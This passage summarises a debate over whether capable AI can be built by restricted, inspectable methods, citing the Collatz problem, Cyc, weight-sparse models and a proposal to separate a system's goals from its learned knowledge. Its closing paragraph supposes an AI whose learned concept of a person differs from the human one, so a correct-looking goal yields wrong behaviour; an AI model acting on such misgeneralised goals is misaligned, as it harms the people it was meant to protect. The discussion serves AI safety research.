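The argument for restriction comes from computer security. Engineers make complex software secure by limiting how people write it, rather than trying to secure any working program later. It is easy to write a program that is certain to stop, but for some existing programs nobody can tell whether they will. The microprocessor supports this view. Engineers understand it because people designed it, and methods that ignored the design revealed little.

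Supporters of restriction also used the Collatz problem as an example. It concerns a procedure that takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades, but nobody in the debate knew of a proof that every starting number eventually reaches 1. A training procedure that accepts any computation with a good score could produce one that is equally difficult to analyse.

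Others replied that a useful guarantee need not cover every case. Computers had already confirmed the conjecture for all numbers up to 2⁷¹, which is more than enough for a program that handles only 64-bit integers. The same reply applies to the hardness results for circuits, because an auditor needs an answer for only one network and a limited range of inputs.

The more serious objection is that restricted methods have not produced capable AI. The Cyc project spent decades entering everyday facts by hand, but systems that learned large tables of numbers overtook it. Translating those numbers into a graph with billions of unlabelled arrows would not make them easier to understand. If a capable system must contain a great deal of information, a complete account of it will be long in any notation.

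Supporters of restriction can answer that people do not need to understand every fact. A learning method could store its concepts in a known format, or it could keep knowledge of the world separate from the part that sets goals and makes decisions, so that only the decision-making part has to be readable. Current language models are not built this way, since training produces their knowledge and decision-making together in the same weights.

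The disagreement is therefore largely about whether anyone can impose such a division without losing too much ability. Weight-sparse models show that doing so can take much more computation. One participant argued that people should agree to use a safer method even if it works less well, but that requires every developer to accept the disadvantage.

Separating goals from knowledge would not remove the need for inspection either. A goal such as protecting people has to refer to the system's learned concept of a person. If that concept differs from the human one, a goal that looks right may still lead to the wrong behaviour, so someone would have to inspect the learned knowledge, which nobody designed.
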